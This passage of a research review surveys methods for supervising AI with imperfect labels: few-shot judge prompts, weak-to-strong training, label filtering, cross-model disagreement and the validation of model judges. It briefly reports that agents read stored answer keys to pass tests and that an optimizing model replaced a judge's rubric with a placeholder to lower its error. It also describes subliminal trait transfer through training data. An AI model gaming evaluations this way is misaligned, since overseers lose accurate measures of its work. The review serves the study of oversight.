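Wrong examples also did little harm in an experiment in *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026). The paper's system keeps a memory of useful reasoning steps while a model works through a series of problems. The model first answers each problem ten times. If enough of the answers agree, the system treats the majority answer as correct, explores more solutions, and saves general advice from them, such as simplifying an expression by substitution. Small classifiers learn which advice tends to lead to the majority answer. When the ten answers disagree, the system uses this memory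 to search for a solution.

GPT-4.1-mini gave confident answers to 17 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and four of those answers were wrong. Tong and Gong compared a system that learned from all 17 answers with one that learned from only the 13 correct ones. Accuracy was 60.3% with the wrong answers included and 60.0% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. With no memory to learn from, accuracy was 53.3%.

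The memory stores steps rather than final answers, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain good steps. Raters who didn't know which answers were correct scored a sample of steps from 0 to 2 for local correctness. The average was 1.40 for problems the model had confidently got wrong and 1.85 for those it had got right. A verdict in a judge's prompt has no separate steps that could still be useful, so an example with a wrong verdict misleads the judge.

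The comparison also leaves out the most direct harm, because the system returns its majority answer on confident problems without consulting the memory. The four mistakes therefore stay in the results whichever memory it uses. The memory could affect only about 13 problems. The result is good evidence against a large effect on those problems but weak evidence about other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about 32 of the 159 confident answers were wrong, and Tong and Gong did not repeat the comparison there. They warn that agreement may be a poor guide to correctness when the model is weak at the task.

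The system still needs some labels, because the share of answers that must agree is set slightly below the model's accuracy on a small labeled validation set. GPT-4.1-mini got only about 45% of the AIME 2025 problems right when it answered directly, so the system may have treated an answer as "confident" when fewer than half of the ten answers agreed.

### The share of "yes" verdicts

Ahmad and colleagues studied the balance of the labels rather than their correctness. One model answered questions about short videos, and a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four examples with "yes" or "no" verdicts. The researchers changed the examples but kept the answers the same, so the answers could not have caused any change in the judge's verdicts.

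They compared the judge with people on 200 answers from each of two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two annotators labelled every answer, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled their disagreements. The agreement figures below follow from the numbers of errors that the paper reports:

| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | NExT-QA: acceptance compared with people's | NExT-QA: agreement with people | MSVD-QA: acceptance compared with people's | MSVD-QA: agreement with people |
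|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +1.5 points | 68.5% | +0.5 points | 69.5% |
| Two (first set) | −1.0 | 59.0% | −2.0 | 63.0% |
| Two (second set) | −1.5 | 65.5% | +2.5 | 70.5% |
| Three | +29.5 | 63.5% | +19.5 | 67.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted 86% of the NExT-QA answers, whereas people accepted 56.5%. Three "no" examples did not make it correspondingly strict.

This change barely affected the judge's agreement with people, because the judge accepted more bad answers but also rejected fewer good ones. Agreement was 63.5% with three "yes" examples, in the middle of the range for the other prompts. A researcher who measured only accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues did in their test of labels, could conclude that the examples made no difference.

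People considered 87 of the 200 NExT-QA answers unacceptable. An overseer who reviewed only the answers that the judge rejected would miss 66 of these 87 with the lenient prompt and 33 to 40 with the other prompts. With the lenient prompt, a developer who measured quality by the acceptance rate would also see an apparent improvement of about 30 points in a system that had not changed.

A biased teacher can create this imbalance by accident. Suppose half of the outputs in a pool are acceptable, and a model-based teacher labels 95% of the acceptable ones and 45% of the rest "yes", which is 70% of the pool. Four examples drawn at random will include at least three "yes" verdicts 65% of the time, compared with 31% if the labels were true. Choosing two examples of each kind, as Ahmad and colleagues recommend, restores the balance, but about a third of the "yes" examples would still be wrong.

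The evidence for a one-sided effect is weak. Only one set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, and its mix of questions differed from the others. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix can't explain such a large jump, because accuracy differed by only about nine points between types of question. They also report that a single "yes" example led to more acceptances than a single "no" example, by 5 points on one collection and 7 on the other. But acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example they used, so differences of this size could easily reflect other features of the examples. In those tests, the example also influenced the model that wrote the answers.

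Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples push it further while "no" examples first have to overcome the lean. They didn't measure this directly, and with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four comparisons. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) provides some independent support. It tested whether models given no examples could judge if Wikipedia articles were relevant to a search. On one collection, the same Llama model accepted 90% of the relevant articles but also about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search engines had ranked highly. GPT-4.1-mini was much stricter, accepting 61% of the relevant articles and 22% of those irrelevant ones. If the explanation is right, a strict judge might respond more to "no" examples than to "yes" ones, so the pattern found in one small model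 may not hold for others.

Examples can change a model's behaviour even when every label is correct. Saha and colleagues also showed models six examples that people had marked, then asked them to pick out the relevant passages in an article. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini found 81% of the relevant text, and 58% of what it picked was relevant. With another set, it found 67% of the relevant text, and 61% of what it picked was relevant. The sets differed mainly in the length of the articles. The set that gave Llama its best overall score was not the best for GPT-4.1-mini on every measure. If such a model selects evidence for a person, the examples in its prompt partly determine what that person sees.

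Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend averaging results over at least four sets of examples. Without true labels for the outputs, developers can also grade the same outputs using different shares of "yes" examples in the judge's prompt and compare the acceptance rates. A large difference would show that the verdicts depend on the prompt, but only trusted labels could show which rate was closer to the truth.

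## Model experiments: filtering a weak teacher's labels and tracing its errors

A wrong label in a judge's prompt does harm only while the prompt is in use, but a model trained on that label can retain the mistake. Many experiments on this problem use weak-to-strong training, in which the student is more capable than its teacher.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves:

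1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels for a task, which made it the teacher.
2. The teacher labelled new items, and a larger model trained on these pseudo-labels.
3. Another copy of the larger model trained on true labels, to estimate how well the student could do. Its accuracy is the "ceiling".

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

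If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%.

The models shared GPT-4's general design but varied widely in size. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. For predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, it was usually only about 10%.

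A student can do better than its teacher because it learned a lot before training on the teacher's labels. The labels may only need to show it which task to do. But training also rewards the student for matching wrong labels, so with unlimited data it should end up copying the teacher, with a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues found signs that students copied their teachers' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right, but real students often agreed more than that. On the chatbot answers, students much larger than their teachers became more accurate and then less accurate within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on this task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires true labels.

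A change to the training objective helped more. The new objective rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some tasks the change made little difference or did harm. It can help only if the student's confident predictions are better than the labels they override.

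Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had no particular practice at imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes.

### Scattered and systematic mistakes

Whether a student copies a mistake depends partly on how easy the mistake is to predict. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions with simple classifiers that used a frozen language model's internal features.

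In the first version, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes and ended up hardly better than the teacher. In the second, the researchers flipped true labels at random until the labels were no more accurate than the first teacher's. The student then did much better than its labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. In the third, the researchers added random mistakes to the labels of a predictable teacher, and the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy because it averaged out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

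As in Li and Cai's theory, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different students, and unlabelled data can't show which set is better. In another test, Burns and colleagues put all the mistakes on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes.

### Predicting when the teacher is right

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) treat weak-to-strong training as a problem of selecting labels. A trust function scores each of the teacher's labels from 0 to 1 by estimating how likely the label is to be right. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes as input the teacher's internal state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer at the final token of its answer.

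1. The teacher answers questions from a benchmark with known answers.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The network learns to predict these marks from the teacher's internal state.
4. The teacher labels a new set of questions, and the student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

The second step still requires true labels, but they come from an older task instead of the new one. For general knowledge, the network learned from true labels in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then scored labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, it learned from one set of problems and scored labels on a harder one. In the chess experiment, however, the true labels came from the same collection of puzzles as the student's training data, so that test assumes someone can label part of the actual task.

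The trust function worked well on new questions in the same format but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. An overseer would therefore need a labelled task that resembles the unlabelled one, and would find it hard to check how similar they are without labels.

The researchers compared the trust function with other ways of choosing the same number of labels. These are some of the results, as percentages of test questions answered correctly:

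| | Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Chess, OLMo2-13B | Chess, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 | 4.3 | 28.5 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 | 18.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random teacher labels | 74.7 | 86.0 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Trained on the teacher's most confident labels | 75.1 | 85.7 | 25.6 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Trained on labels the trust function chose | 80.9 | 87.1 | 26.6 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
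| Trained on true labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 27.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

The trust function helped most with OLMo on knowledge questions. Random teacher labels barely improved that student, while the labels the trust function selected brought it within 0.3 points of the score from training on true labels. The trust function had much less room to help Qwen, because random labels already brought it within a point of that score. It also had little room to help in mathematics, where random labels brought the student within 1.4 points of one trained on true labels. Selected labels brought it within 0.8 points, although about 31% of them were wrong. Because random labels did nearly as well, this test provides little evidence about how much wrong labels matter.

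In Qwen's chess result, selected teacher labels did better than true ones, mainly because of the choice of puzzles. The student with true labels trained on randomly chosen puzzles and scored 39.9%. When it trained on the trust function's puzzles, with the recorded solutions in place of the teacher's moves, it scored 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but this alone doesn't explain the gain for the largest student, which scored only 35.9% with random puzzles of matching difficulty. Some of the "true" labels were also questionable, since a chess engine often rated the teacher's move higher when it differed from the recorded one.

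Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each trained student became the teacher of a larger one. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles. It solved 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model, and 39.1% at the end of a chain without filtering. The chain needs more true labels than a single step because each trust function reads one model's internal state, so every new teacher needs its own. The researchers chose chess for this experiment because the collection of puzzles was large enough to train several trust functions.

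To decide how many labels to keep, they suggest checking a small sample from the new task, which is a use of anchor labels. If a share r of the n checked labels above some score is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above that score is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Even if every checked label is correct, it takes 150 of them to bring the limit just under 10%. The formula holds for a score chosen in advance, so trying many scores and keeping the best one requires a stricter version. In the paper's test, a limit of 10% left 16% of the pool.

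### What a filter throws away

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a filter that needs no true labels. The teacher answers each mathematics question ten times, and the filter keeps the question if a large enough share of the answers agree.

A stricter filter kept questions that were more accurately labeled but easier. On MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, the average level fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the filter became stricter, students first improved and then got worse.

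Wrong labels can't be the whole reason, because Burns and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on hard ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Filtering can therefore raise the average score without helping, or while slightly hurting, performance on the hard cases, where an overseer is most likely to need help.

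Shi, Cheng and colleagues try to recover the hard questions in a second stage. The newly trained student answers the questions that the filter discarded, and those on which its own answers agree go back into the training set. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on everything. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were:

| Student | All of the teacher's labels | After filtering | After the second stage |
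|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary filtering. The paper reports a PGR of 120.5% for Llama, which means the student beat one trained on true labels, but only by about 1.1 points on 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance. The percentage is high because the gap between teacher and ceiling was small. The reported figures imply that the teacher scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.4%, a gap of 5.6 points. The results are also the best over several filter settings, and finding the best setting requires true labels. If the student makes the same mistake consistently, that mistake could also pass the student's own filter in the second stage and be used as a label.

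Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep all the questions but use a classifier to decide whether the student or the teacher labels each one. The classifier estimates the probability that the student already knows the answer. If that probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the teacher's label stays, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The classifier gave 99.6% to a question about which disease occurs when cells divide without control, and 13% to one that proposed "acid snow" as the result of air pollution dissolving in rain.

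With GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student, this method reached 83.3% on science questions, compared with 77.9% for training on all the teacher's labels, 82.2% for the best competing method and 93.4% for training on true labels. On yes/no questions about short passages, it reached only 68.6%, compared with 65.9% for all the teacher's labels and 89.9% for true labels.

Like the trust function, the classifier is trained on true labels from other tasks. Changing its training dataset shifted the student's accuracy by less than a point on the two tasks Lang and colleagues tested, so the labelled task doesn't have to closely match the target task. But these were all ordinary question-answering datasets, and a student's confident errors on a new subject may also look like knowledge.

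### Disagreement as a warning sign

A teacher that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten passes a test of its own consistency. A second model might catch the mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer, and they record the probability p that it gives to each of the answer's T tokens. Their main score is *cross-model perplexity*, or CMP:

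CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p)

If an answer has two tokens and the verifier gives both a probability of 0.9, CMP is 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, CMP is 10, which suggests that the answer may be wrong. A second score, *cross-model entropy* (CME), measures how uncertain the verifier is at each position, whichever token the answer contains. Both scores take little compute because the verifier doesn't have to generate any text, and neither uses true labels.

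The researchers did use true labels to test the scores. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points:

| Warning signal | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
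|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier says whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier answers the question itself, and a program compares the answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| First model answers ten times, and a program measures how much the meaning varies | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

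On mathematics, having the verifier solve the problem worked far better than either of the low-compute scores. Asking it directly whether an answer was right worked badly on every task. CMP improved on the first model's own uncertainty mainly for multiple-choice questions, where it averaged 0.727 over all pairs, against 0.595. For trivia without a source text, the model's own uncertainty was slightly better (0.779 against 0.750). No single score was best on every task, so choosing one for a new task would require some labels or a guess about which of these tasks the new one resembles.

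The scores fail when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge. In every pair they tested, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiments don't show that a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes this way.

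Agreement between models can also be a poor way to select training labels. In one comparison, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students only on knowledge questions where two weak teachers agreed. This helped the largest OLMo student, which scored 76.7% compared with 74.7% for random labels, but the largest Qwen student did slightly worse (85.1% compared with 86.0%). Selecting for agreement may have removed useful hard questions, or the teachers may have shared many of their mistakes, but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

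### When models make the same mistakes

Signals of this kind will become less useful if models' mistakes grow more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether this is happening. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that they would expect from two independent models:

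similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they err independently, both are right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. (The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to every option.) Only the expected agreement requires true labels, because it depends on how accurate the models are.

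The researchers compared 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the data can't show whether the trend has continued.

Model judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Nine judges marked written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had answered only 41% of the multiple-choice versions correctly and Llama 51%. A judge can therefore still be biased when it isn't one of the models being compared.

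In weak-to-strong training, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85 over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, but it shrank to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. They note that they haven't shown that similarity is the cause, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

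Goel and colleagues also measured how often the student repeated the teacher's mistakes, using a copy of the student trained on true labels for comparison. On test items that the teacher got wrong and the comparison model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The tasks have two possible answers, so the student gave the same wrong answer as the teacher on the other 28.1%. On items that the teacher got right and the comparison model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute these correct answers to knowledge that only the teacher could have supplied. Some of these may be ordinary variation, because two copies of a model trained on different labels will disagree on some items anyway, and when they disagree on a question with two options, one of them must be right.

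An invented example shows what happens when a related model filters the labels. A teacher labels 1,000 items and gets 200 wrong. On 100 of these its mistakes are scattered, and on the other 100 the filtering model makes the same mistake. The filter keeps labels that match its own answers, which are 90% of the right labels, 20% of the scattered mistakes and all of the shared ones:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
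|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 800 | 720 |
| Scattered mistakes | 100 | 20 |
| Shared mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 20% | 14.3% |
| Share of labels with a shared mistake | 10% | 11.9% |

The filter made the labels more accurate, but it mostly removed mistakes that a student could have averaged out. Shared mistakes now make up a larger part of the training data, and if they follow a pattern, the student is likely to learn it.

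### What a test of correctness doesn't check

Even data without visible mistakes can change a student in unwanted ways. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and others (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences never mentioned cats, but a student trained on them sometimes acquired the preference and named cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and others called this *subliminal learning* and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

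A filter for wrong answers or suspicious words would have nothing to remove here. It is less clear how general the effect is. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models. Researchers also deliberately gave the teacher its trait. Still, the experiments are a reason to test students for more than accuracy on the task, particularly after LoRA training, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues used for their knowledge and chess students.

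A filter can also select for correct verdicts without improving the reasons given for them. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, trained a very small language model to judge claims about restaurants from excerpts of evidence, labeling each claim supported, refuted or undecided for lack of evidence. The model also had to answer requests for a recommendation or abstain. Three teacher models each wrote a verdict, a rationale and citations for 4,330 cases.

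The filter estimated whether each teacher's verdict was right. It learned this from 353 cases with human labels, so it wasn't label-free either, and nobody had independently checked its scores on the other 3,977 cases. One student trained on every response, another on those that passed the filter, and a third on the same selection with extra weight for high scores. A fourth learned from the dataset's own labels, most of which did not come from human annotators. Feng tested each version on 267 cases and averaged the results over three training runs. Annotators then read 20 positive outputs per version from one run, where "positive" means that the model answered a request or called a claim supported or refuted:

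| Training data | Accuracy | Gave a positive verdict when it should have held back | Audited outputs that the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teacher responses | 46.8% | 63.2% | 1 of 20 |
| Filtered responses | 66.0% | 13.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Filtered and weighted responses | 63.4% | 13.5% | 0 of 20 |
| The dataset's own labels | 58.8% | 43.4% | 7 of 20 |

Filtering seems to have made the student more accurate and safer, but the weighted student had also moved a long way towards always holding back. A program that always held back would be right on 156 of the 267 cases (58.4%) and would never give a positive verdict by mistake. In two of its three runs, the weighted student called all 167 claims undecided. On average it recognised only 3% of the supported claims, compared with 79% for the student trained on everything, and neither student recognised any refuted claims. The weighted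 student's highest probabilities for a positive verdict in those two runs were just below the required 0.55, so a slightly lower threshold might have changed these results.

The audit doesn't show whether filtering improved the students' use of evidence. Finding 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, and the annotators read different cases for each version. In the audited run, the weighted student accepted no claims, so all 20 of its outputs must have been recommendations, while the other samples could include verdicts on claims. Feng also changed the sampling plan after seeing the automatic results, but before the annotators began.

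The annotators found that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful rationale. They judged 11 of the weighted student's 20 rationales faithful, compared with 5 of 20 for the student trained on everything, but all 20 of the weighted student's outputs contained something that the evidence didn't support. The filter had checked only whether a teacher's verdict matched the human label, so a response with the right verdict and an invented detail could pass. If an overseer is going to read a model's reasons or citations, the people who select its training data need to check those separately.

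## Checking a selection method when the true answers are unknown

Most of the experiments described so far used held-out true labels to score the results. An organisation that selects evidence or examples for its own overseers often has no such labels for the work it cares about. It can test the selector on a different task, compare the selector's judgements with people's, look for contradictions, or pay for a small number of labels. Each of these relies on an assumption that may be false.

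### Tasks where experts hold back the answers

*Sandwiching* tests a method on a task where the AI knows more than the overseer but less than experts. For instance, people without medical training might use a selector's quotations to judge an AI's medical answers, and doctors would score their verdicts. Experimenters can compare overseers with and without the quotations, and neither the selector nor the overseers see a true label. Samuel Bowman's 2022 trial with a chatbot used this approach, and the debate experiments created a similar gap by hiding a story from the judge.

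Results from the task that the experts could mark can mislead about another task, even if overseers behave the same way on both. Suppose overseers accept 90% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time on the test task, 92% of the answers they accept are right. If it is right only 40% of the time on the real task, that share falls to 67%.

A judge that passes a test with obvious differences between answers may also be much less reliable when the differences are small. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare answers to the same question. The models contradicted themselves about three times as often when all the answers came from one capable model as when they came from six models of varying ability.

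*Peerify* shows how much a model's scores on a test and on the real task can differ. The benchmark's main task is to decide whether a paper supports a reviewer's claim about it. It also includes a check of 500 claims taken directly from papers, for which the right label is always "supported". With one method of finding relevant passages, the model o4-mini labelled 90.4% of these correctly. A program that labelled everything "supported" would have scored 100%, so the check could not show whether o4-mini can recognise an unsupported claim. On 300 claims from real reviews, the same setup matched the human labels only 25.7% of the time, and labelling every claim "partially supported" would have scored 35.7%. Part of the drop may have come from a difference in evidence, because the labels for real reviews drew on the authors' replies and o4-mini saw only passages from the paper.

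The answers also have to stay hidden from the agents being tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found stored answer keys in their working environment and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. The system now includes *canary cases*, which no honest agent can pass. One example would be a question whose answer in the key is deliberately false, since an agent that gives that answer has probably read the key. Canary cases can reveal this kind of cheating but not ordinary mistakes.

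### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert known errors into the real material. They make some correct outputs wrong and count how many of these errors an overseer catches.

Suppose overseers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, a rate of 60%, and also find 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there are about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, and they missed about 20. If they catch real errors at only half that rate, there are about 100, and they missed about 70. The overseers can't tell from the planted errors which estimate is closer.

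*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used planted changes to test seven model judges on whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one place to all places. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". A third group changed only the format, tone or clause order. Three annotators, who did not know which version had been edited, decided whether each edit made the claim stronger.

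On average, the judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, so testing them only on harmless edits would have made them look reliable. Even a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% on that test.

The judges changed their verdict on 44.5% of the edits that widened a claim by extending it to a new domain, but on only 21.0% of those that made a claim more certain by removing a hedge. Some of the other edits may have changed a judge's score without changing the verdict, because the researchers used a cut-off to turn each graded score into a verdict.

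Planting errors reliably is difficult. Of the 288 edits meant to strengthen a claim, 42 did not do so according to most annotators. Some edits meant to be harmless did change the claim, because a model meant to add only filler inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch, most annotators thought the padding had changed the claim in 67% of cases. This fell to 11% after the researchers added a filter for such phrases. Without the annotators, the test would have penalised judges for responding correctly to these faulty edits.

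A test with planted errors also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. If the selector's designers hold a misconception that the selector reproduces, they are unlikely to include it in the test.

### Agreement with people

Developers usually validate a model judge by measuring how often it matches human ratings. Several people rate each item, the majority rating becomes the label, and the developers choose the judge that matches the most labels.

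Guerdan and colleagues show how this can lead to the wrong choice when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose raters must call a comment either toxic or not toxic, and a share t choose "toxic". Let β be the share of the other raters who would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. The total share who consider "toxic" reasonable is then

t + β(1 − t)

If 40% of raters label a comment "toxic" and the rest choose "not toxic", the majority label is "not toxic". But suppose 30% of those who chose "not toxic" also consider "toxic" reasonable (β = 0.3). Then 58% of all raters consider "toxic" reasonable, and a website might want to remove the comment. The researchers prove that ratings that allow only one answer cannot reveal β, even if nobody makes a careless mistake. A judge that chooses differently from people when both labels are reasonable can therefore appear better or worse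 than it is.

The paper illustrates the problem with five commercial models and a public set of comments rated for toxicity. Standard validation selected Claude Sonnet 3.5. With β at 0.3, Sonnet's decisions to allow or remove a comment matched people's decisions 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. This gap is the basis for the paper's claim that standard validation can select a judge that does 34% worse than the best alternative.

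The result depends heavily on β, whose value the researchers assumed. With β at zero, Sonnet matched people's decisions 61% of the time and Mistral Small only 6%. As β rose to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, Mistral Small's score rose to 26%, 52%, 84% and 100%. A judge that called every comment toxic could produce the same pattern, because more comments count as toxic as β rises. If that is what happened, Mistral Small's advantage had little to do with telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

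A newer version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, provides broader evidence from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The largest gap it reports is 31%. Both percentages are worst cases, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

To reduce the problem, developers can let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option with a clear meaning. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. One rating is still a poor guide to what people in general think, since decisions based on a single rating differed from the whole population's on 30% of items in another simulation.

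### When agreement is too easy

Labels that everyone agrees on may still be a poor test of a judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues use *validation power* for a label set's ability to show when a judge is not measuring what it should. If superficial features such as length predict the labels, a judge can match many labels without assessing the content.

The researchers measured this on five public sets of labels, using simple predictors that had access only to surface form. When the predictors were given pairs of answers, as a judge would be, they reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would give 50%. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues cite 63% agreement among MT-Bench's annotators. Ties may be counted differently in the two percentages, but the comparison suggests that a judge that doesn't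 understand the answers could match people about as often as people match each other.

Removing one superficial clue can create another. In part of RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, the better answer is never longer than the worse one. This stops a judge from succeeding by choosing longer answers, but choosing the shorter one is right for 59.7% of the pairs. The same label sets seemed sound when the predictors saw one answer at a time, so developers need to check the labels in the form their judge will use.

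Labels can be correct even when surface features such as length predict them, because a longer answer may be better if it covers more. Developers can check whether a judge does more than follow length by measuring how often it matches the labels on items where a length-based predictor fails. Suppose the predictor matches 670 of 1,000 labels and the judge matches 750, or 75%. The judge might match all 670 labels that the predictor matches, but only 80 of the other 330, or 24%.

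A similar comparison would have exposed a failure described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. One model, the judge, rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. In one revision, the second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings in the required format, and the software filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder. If the developers had first calculated the error of a program that always answers 3, they would have known that an error of 0.92 was possible without judging the code at all.

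Overall agreement is also misleading when most outputs are good. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then check each other's feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a checker can miss most of the invalid feedback and still agree with the experts often. A checker that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback agrees with them 90.7% of the time, and one that accepts everything agrees 92.5% of the time. A developer who chose a checker by agreement would reject Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%. It accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so it would agree with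 the experts only about 81.5% of the time.

The experiment covered one task and models released by mid-2025, so current models may do better. But the calculation is a reason to report the two rates separately for any model. When a selector decides which outputs people see, the share of invalid outputs it catches shows how many mistakes it lets through.

### Contradictions

A consistency test needs no labels. SAGE, the test that Feng, Wang and colleagues developed, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. The researchers then calculate two measures:

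- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs for which the judge does not give the same result in both orders. If it prefers whichever answer comes first, it contradicts itself.
- *Total order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits.
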